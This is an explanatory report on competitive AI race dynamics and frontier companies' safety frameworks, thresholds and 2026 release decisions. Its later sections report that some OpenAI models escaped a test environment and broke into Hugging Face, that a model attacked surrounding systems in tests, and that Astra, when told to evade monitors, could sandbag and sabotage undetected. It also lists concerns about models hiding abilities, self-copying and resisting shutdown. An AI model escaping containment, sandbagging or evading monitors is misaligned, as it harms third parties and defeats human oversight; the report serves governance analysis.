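For a company, the prize is mostly money. If it comes second, it can sell a slightly worse model or merge with the winner, and even if it went bankrupt, its shareholders and staff would survive. They would also benefit if a rival's AI cured diseases. Enmity between companies should therefore be fairly low, unless executives care about winning for its own sake. Companies could lower it further by agreeing in advance to share extraordinary profits, a proposal that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyses with a version of Armstrong's model.

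A state's leaders may think they are competing for security or even independence. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain, an ally, would trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, but think an adversary such as Russia might. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

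Competing firms also have a government that can impose the same rule on all of them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the effect of such a rule on three companies, from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

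The companies in this model race because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates and wants the commercial prize for arriving early. Gan calculates that the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. The figure falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%.

One company that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. Extra safety work is also a poor substitute for a speed limit. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, reduces the risk only to 53.6%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race, because it requires audits but does not limit speed.

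Gan took the 75% assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race as fast as he assumed. His figures therefore show how much a common rule could matter if the danger is large and competition is intense, but they are not evidence for either condition.

Companies might restrain themselves without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced and by 5% if both kept pace with safety research. Both would be better off keeping pace if racing brought a chance of disaster equivalent to more than about 5% a year. When the danger is low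 enough, the firms race. When it is high enough, only keeping pace is stable. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Pacing is easier to sustain when each firm can see what the other is doing. If a firm can hide its most advanced models for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking the truce more tempting. Armstrong's model, in which knowledge of rivals often increases the danger, leaves out this benefit of openness because the teams choose only once. Openness may therefore help rivals that are trying to keep an agreement, but be dangerous when they can only react by hurrying.

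Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the same reasoning may apply to the United States and China. States need self-enforcing agreements more than companies do, because no court can compel a great power to keep its word. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers one solution. According to *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology with countries that gave up pursuing nuclear weapons, so those countries got something in return for staying out of the race.

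Competition between states can prevent a government from ending a race between domestic companies. A regulator can stop that race, but it may hesitate if it thinks foreign companies will keep going.

### Experiments and simulation games

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a simple race. They analysed the choices of 338 people. The design builds on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who ignore safety move faster but may suffer a setback.

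In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average was nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split it. But a player who won or tied could lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

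Two players who always chose Safe could each expect about 59 units. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 if the maximum risk was 10%, but 27 if it was 60% and only 7 if it was 90%. Participants still chose Unsafe often in all three groups. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that those who disliked risk in a separate test would play more safely. The results supported neither prediction.

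The payoffs help explain why the level of risk made so little difference. The race was extremely decisive, in the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues, because a single Unsafe move in nine rounds won the whole prize against a rival who always chose Safe. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that one move created only a 10% chance of losing everything and raised a player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

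The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, seeing the rival choose Unsafe raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 80% to 90%. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate suggested that those further behind were less likely to choose Unsafe again.

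The experiment varied only the risk, and every participant had a rival, so it cannot show how much competition contributed to the choices they made. Participants also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment left out the risk that real developers impose on other people.

Simulation games are more realistic but harder to measure. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and technology companies trying to develop transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, lasting almost 200 hours in total. An independent specialist questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

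They recalled that companies generally raced, and often neglected safety internally while emphasising it to governments. Companies then tended to join blocs led by their own country. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner of the kind Armstrong's model assumes. In other games, the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always depended on cooperation, but this usually required governments to step in, and deception was common even after the players had signed an agreement.

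These are facilitators' impressions rather than counts of how often each thing happened. The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it cannot show whether real companies and governments would race. The game is better evidence of how agreements might fail once a race has begun.

### The dispute over the term "arms race"

In a traditional arms race, two states build up weapons because each fears the other's. Most frontier AI, by contrast, comes from companies that build it mainly to sell to businesses and consumers, and a better Chinese medical model does not make Americans less safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues also distinguish competitions to stockpile existing weapons, where the main dangers are war and waste, from races for a new technology that could itself cause a disaster. Another objection is that winning may not be worth unlimited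 risk, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers.

People justify building dangerous systems by arguing that if one country stops, its rival will build them anyway. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes this argument. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

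Armstrong's payoffs show when that description is correct. Suppose racing brings a probability p of disaster, a side that races alone always wins, and two equally matched sides each win half the time. If both are careful, each can expect 1 − e/2. A side that races against a careful rival can expect 1 − p. Racing alone is worthwhile only if p is less than e/2, which is 30% when enmity is 0.6. If p is higher, a side that trusts its rival to be careful should be careful too. But if it expects the rival to race, it still does better by racing than by letting the rival win, because the probability of disaster is the same either way.

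Above the threshold, the two sides are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. If both held back, neither would want to start racing, but mutual suspicion could still lead them to race. Calling the situation an arms race may add to that suspicion. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion for two countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The countries are likely to accelerate development when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation is more stable.

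People who compare AI to the nuclear arms race can argue that the comparison doesn't depend on AI being a weapon. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies it to companies as well as armies, because in both cases racing can serve each competitor's short-term interests and leave everyone worse off. This argument requires only that precautions take time and that competitors mind losing. It supports the claim that competition increases danger, but it doesn't show that a country has no choice except to race.

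## How AI companies write limits on risk into their safety frameworks

A developer that expects competition to make it less cautious can decide in advance which dangers would make it stop or add safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed in 2023 that companies adopt such policies, and Anthropic published one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which severe risks a developer tests for, which safeguards those risks require and who decides.

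*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos, Roger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the parts of a company's safety framework should fit together. The company first states its risk tolerance. It then chooses a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous a model is, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a matching level that keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance.

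Suppose a company will accept a model only if, with safeguards on, it raises novices' success rate at a dangerous task by at most 10 percentage points. If the model raises the rate by 20 points without safeguards, the safeguards must block half of that increase, and if it raises the rate by 50 points, they must block 80%. The company can adopt this rule before it knows what its next model can do. Anyone who sees the measured increase without safeguards and the share that the safeguards block can check whether the company followed the rule.

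OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) all link safeguards to models' abilities, but none contains a pair of numbers like this.

### Which dangers count

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. The danger must be plausible, and the company must be able to measure the AI abilities behind it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also go beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

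Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research all qualify for OpenAI's main list. Persuasion does not, so OpenAI removed it from the framework in 2025 and now relies on its usage rules. Because a danger must be measurable to qualify, OpenAI can also leave one off the main list when nobody knows how to test for it properly. It keeps a separate research list that includes a model's ability to hide what it can do during tests, to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to undermine its own safeguards. OpenAI has sketched a response to each of these but has not set thresholds.

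The other companies set thresholds for different risks. Google DeepMind adds nuclear and radiological weapons and, on an exploratory basis, large-scale manipulation. Anthropic has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and for the automation of research, but none for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Meta replaced its earlier framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework defines thresholds by the catastrophic outcomes a model could lead to in cybersecurity, in chemistry and biology, and through loss of control.

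OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It covers manipulation and loss of control, and its threshold for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would count as severe under this document but not under the Preparedness Framework.

### Where the companies draw the line

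OpenAI sets two levels for each danger. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels beneath some of them, for harm that would be significant but not severe. It has set two so far, one for weapons and one for models that are stealthy enough, and understand their own situation well enough, that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

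The three companies define comparable thresholds in noticeably different terms:

| Danger | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives meaningful help to a novice with basic relevant training | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
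| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | No separate level | Substitutes for the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need |
| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No threshold |
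| Automated AI research | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |

A model that could do researchers' work at four times their cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's. If AI tripled a company's rate of progress, it would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, which requires either a fivefold increase or a model that is a superhuman researcher. Google DeepMind also has an earlier threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated progress, but gives no figure for it.

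Anthropic acknowledges that its research threshold has been hard to define, and it revised the definition in July 2026. If progress would have fallen to half its former pace without AI, but AI tools restored the old pace, AI would have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to capture the start of runaway acceleration rather than any large contribution by AI.

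Another weakness of measuring past progress is that a company learns it has crossed the threshold only after the models that sped up its research have been in use for some time. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling its speed measure a lagging indicator and pairing it with a leading one.

Google DeepMind's weapons and cyber thresholds refer to expected harm, so they are closer to risk thresholds than OpenAI's are. But the company does not give a figure for "severe", so a tester has to decide how many deaths or how much damage counts as severe.

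### How a company tests a model against its thresholds

A chatbot that refuses to discuss pathogens may still be capable of giving detailed information about them. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available tools. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because outsiders may later find ways to elicit more from the same model. OpenAI runs automated tests first and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. If it needs more evidence after those tests, it can commission slower studies, such as laboratory trials and work by outside experts.

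To get early warning, Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" at the point where a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It carries out that assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if their abilities have improved enough to cast doubt on the earlier conclusion.

Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests that the company specified beforehand, but since 2024 it has asked its staff to make a reasoned case about what a model can do. The company found that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms.

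That flexibility makes the outcome harder to check and has not removed the uncertainty. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" when it explained the February rewrite of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing such easy tests did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended.

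When Anthropic and OpenAI could not show that a model was below a risk threshold, both treated it as having crossed the threshold. This precaution is much harder to take when crossing the threshold means stopping development than when it means adding filters.

### What the safeguards have to achieve

OpenAI will release a model that has reached its High capability threshold only when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users, and giving access only to people it trusts. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set a pass mark, but the framework does not include the pass marks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, approves of the general direction for preventing misuse but finds it very unclear how much assurance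 would be enough.

When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not yet worked out what protection would be adequate for a model that reaches Critical. The rule was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Because OpenAI writes that standard, it also largely controls how long a halt would last. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company has since placed its first model at this level.

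Google DeepMind requires safeguards that reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable level". For a model that has crossed a critical threshold, staff must also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For dangers from misuse, these requirements apply to public release but not to internal use or further development. For automated AI research, they also apply to high-risk internal use.

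Separate rules cover theft of a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who steals them can use the model without the developer's safeguards. Google DeepMind adapts a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which level 5 is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. It recommends slightly more than level 2 for models that cross its weapons, cyber or manipulation thresholds, and level 4 for those that can fully automate AI research. But it can accept weaker security if other companies protect similar models no better, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

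Anthropic promises to keep at least its current protections against people using its AI for help with known chemical and biological weapons. These include filters that screen requests and answers, tests by people trying to defeat the filters, and controls against theft. It plans similar protections against new weapons. At the higher thresholds, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems will not cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard itself in all circumstances.

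xAI, the developer of Grok, took a different approach by publishing numbers. xAI (2025) presented its August 2025 framework as a set of quantitative thresholds and measures. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, another LessWrong critique, a model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models state things they do not believe.

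Outsiders can check limits like these but can learn little from them about the danger. If each request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who made 20 requests would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. Whether that matters depends on how useful the answer is and how quickly the company notices, neither of which is covered by a 1-in-20 limit. In the terms used by Campos et al., xAI had set a level for a control indicator without connecting it to a tolerance for harm.

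The critique calls the limits close to meaningless. It also notes that xAI played down a coding model's MASK results because it expected people to use the model mainly for programming. The published limit made no exception for a model's purpose. xAI has since replaced the framework. xAI (2026) sorts the behaviour it tests for into susceptibility to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities with both harmful and legitimate uses.

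### Who signs off

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on releasing a model and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its internal advisory group for one-year terms and can act without waiting for their advice. The board can reverse a decision, and one of its committees can demand information. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over the preparedness team, which does the underlying work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists.

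Google DeepMind leaves the decision to accept residual risk to "the appropriate governance function" but does not say who that is. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April revision, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the company for saying little about its governance and for still relying on internal judgement.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and some internal ones, covering their abilities, the safeguards and the risk that remains. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, approve the report and decide what the company will do. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors and sits outside the normal shareholder structure.

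At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Outside experts have to review a report only if the trust asks them to, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check on whether it followed its own procedures, but the check does not assess whether its decisions were sound.

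Anthropic has to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks. This test is more complete than one that considers only danger, but it does not set a maximum risk. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that would cost society $10 trillion, society broke even at a 2% risk because it stood to gain $200 billion. If Anthropic believed its model would bring the world $1 trillion in benefits, the same reasoning would justify a 10% risk. Anthropic estimates the benefits itself, so it has considerable influence over how much risk is acceptable.

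### What changes when a rival is less careful

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safety requirements if it confirms that a competitor has released or developed a model with the same abilities but without comparable safeguards. A developer in that position may doubt that its own safeguards do much good. OpenAI must also judge that the change will not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

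Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block only 50%. OpenAI could consider blocking only 60%. Attackers who knew about both models would probably use the rival's anyway, so the change might do little harm. It would do more harm if the rival later improved its safeguards and OpenAI was slow to restore its own. If every company had the same clause, all of them could weaken their safeguards towards the level of the least careful developer, though none could use the clause to go below it.

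Google DeepMind considers rivals' models whenever it assesses the residual risk of misuse. If a similar public model has weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release adds little danger. It has not promised to disclose when it relies on this reasoning or to remain more careful than the rival.

The company uses a different baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. Its misuse thresholds refer to the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. A model can cross one of these thresholds, and Google DeepMind can still accept its release partly because it is not much more dangerous than competitors' models. The small marginal risks described earlier can therefore still build up.

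Anthropic has the strictest procedure for decisions that rely on marginal risk. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. If the company also judges that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it has done to seek regulation. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so has considerable influence over whether marginal risk counts as a major factor.

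An appendix to Anthropic's policy describes three situations in which the company will respond to what competitors do:

- If it has a model that crosses the research threshold, or is about to, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
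- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's promises to delay do not cover a close race in which one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic cannot tell whether one is. Strong evidence about every competitor is also hard to get. If Anthropic had four relevant rivals and was 90% sure that each one's precautions were adequate, it could be only about 66% sure that all four were, assuming its judgements were independent. The appendix could still encourage restraint among companies that can observe one another well. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a truce is also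 easiest to sustain under those conditions.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Every company reserves the right to rewrite its framework. Anthropic has published nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Its board approves changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind has published four versions since May 2024 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier safety*). The April version was still the latest in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*).

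OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the existing text dates from 2023, and that models are now approaching or reaching the critical levels it anticipated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company needs an approach that covers training as well as release. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company is working on rules to put this into practice.

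Anthropic's February 2026 revision caused the most controversy. The company had previously committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, so it would have had to pause if they were not ready in time, whatever its rivals were doing. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and reports on its progress. In April it clarified that it might still pause in situations the policy's appendix does not cover.

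Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

When it announced the change, Anthropic also said that ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others that a threshold mattered, that governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and that a single company might be unable to meet the higher safety standards. RAND considers its level 5 security not currently achievable and expects that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher standards loosely enough to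 meet them, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post on LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and pointed out that the promise had never been absolute, because earlier versions allowed for weaker requirements if competitors went ahead without similar precautions. A strict rule could plausibly distort safety work. If crossing a threshold would halt a company's main business, the staff who interpret the tests will be under pressure to find that the model has not crossed it, or that mediocre safeguards are good enough.

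Removing the consequence relieves that pressure, but it also removes much of the protection. The old promise mattered most when adequate safeguards were unavailable and competitors were pressing ahead, which Anthropic now treats as a reason to drop it. A company that will pause only when it would lose little by doing so has not committed to much. Anthropic answers that an ineffective pause helps nobody, so the disagreement depends largely on what a pause by one company would achieve.

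The race models give each side some support. Gan's model suggests that a company pausing alone would achieve much less than a common limit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome can depend on what each firm expects of the other, so a credible promise to pause could help create an expectation of restraint, and withdrawing the promise could weaken that expectation. Neither model includes Anthropic's claim that a careful company does useful safety work by staying at the frontier.

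That claim is also awkward because every developer can make it. If each believes it is more responsible than its rivals, each will conclude that the world is safer if it keeps going, and none will stop. At most one of them can be the most careful, but outsiders may not be able to tell which, and a company has obvious reasons to overrate itself.

In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the unilateral pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of computer scientist Judea Pearl and psychologist Steven Pinker.

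The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should have done instead. Their statement is also compatible with Anthropic being more careful than its competitors, since a company can lead its industry and still fall short of its critics' safety standards or those in its own earlier policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly because its safety framework was comparatively well established.

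### How the frameworks score

SaferAI, a French non-profit, compared twelve companies' frameworks with established practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from Campos and his co-authors. The median company scored 18% and the best 35%. Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance.

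The low scores measure how far the documents fall short of what older high-risk industries would expect, but not how dangerous each company is, since a developer may test carefully despite a vague policy or ignore an excellent one. The total also depends on how SaferAI weighted the criteria, and the benchmark is based on work by its own staff. Some readers may doubt that methods from aviation, with its long record of accidents, suit a technology whose abilities change every few months. SaferAI replies that companies should expect the public to demand a similar level of assurance.

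The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, grades AI companies in six areas and covers more than their safety frameworks. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers, while Anthropic led in the other five areas. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place overall, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades.

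SaferAI's scores date from December 2025 and don't reflect several of the current frameworks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published new versions since then, and Microsoft issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2026. Some of the changes would probably earn higher marks, such as Google DeepMind's earlier warning levels and Anthropic's regular Risk Reports. But neither company's 2026 framework states its risk tolerance, meaning how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the company would refuse to go ahead.

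## What AI companies did when models reached their limits

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models close to the limits in their safety frameworks. OpenAI slowed some training and released its model within a month. Google first released its model to a small group of vetted users. Anthropic carried on until November, when it postponed its next large training run, although no written limit required it to.

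### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI had a serious accident before it first applied its strictest rule. In July 2026, some of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical for cyberattacks, the level at which its framework calls for a halt.

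A few weeks later, OpenAI had to decide what to do about Astra, a new model that had played no part in the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
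| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities |

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked into Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had recently become public. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found new ways to break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system.

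The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Fortune (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause, but OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It announced stricter controls on the same day as the possible Critical rating and let work continue where it met them. If the rule took effect only when OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, the safeguards were already in place and no halt was required. On either reading, the rule set conditions for continuing development but did not stop it.

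It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the rule caused. OpenAI said in September that it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems more secure. In August it had told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. The framework may have delayed Astra's release by up to 27 days, the time between the first warning and the launch. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the original timing was unclear, so the delay could have been much shorter.

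### What Astra's safeguards achieved and cost

OpenAI needed to guard against criminals using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To reduce criminal misuse, it trained the model to refuse more requests, added filters, and monitored accounts for signs of abuse. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

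Whether this made the world safer depends on how much more useful Astra is to an attacker. If each successful request to Astra gave an attacker five times as much help as one to Sol, the better refusals would only cancel out the added danger. The filters and account checks reduce the risk further. OpenAI judged that the safeguards as a whole were sufficient, but outsiders have no published threshold to check that judgement against.

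For the second danger, OpenAI relied on training the model to respect restrictions and on monitoring its actions and written reasoning. It also ran tests, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a difficult task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

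But the same document also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. A fall in the number of flags could therefore partly mean that the monitors miss more. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning within ordinary text. OpenAI regards training as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer, but monitoring became less reliable with Astra, the first model it considered dangerous enough to rate as Critical.

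OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from rebuilding its test environments. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the model activity being monitored. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The safeguards also sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

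OpenAI did not disclose in its release announcement what its internal advisory group had recommended. Astra qualified for release under rules OpenAI wrote, based on tests it chose and a standard it interpreted. That doesn't make the decision wrong, but it makes the case better evidence that the framework influenced OpenAI's behaviour than that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Google's Gemini 4 Argon

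Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026 by giving it to a group of cybersecurity defenders. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google chose them through its Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. In October, Google reported that it could not rule out that Argon had reached the company's critical levels for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

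Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for public release, so Google could keep working on Argon without breaking its rule. By restricting access, it could also offer the model to some users before making it available to everyone. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses how well the company's safeguards resist attempts to get around them and includes testing by outside organisations. It also reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work.

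Giving defenders a model without guardrails makes vetting the main safeguard. If Google admitted 1,000 people, and each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing the model or letting an attacker use their account, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Google may still reduce the overall danger if the other users repair enough flaws before attackers find them. That benefit is largest early on, when few attackers have a model as capable as Argon.

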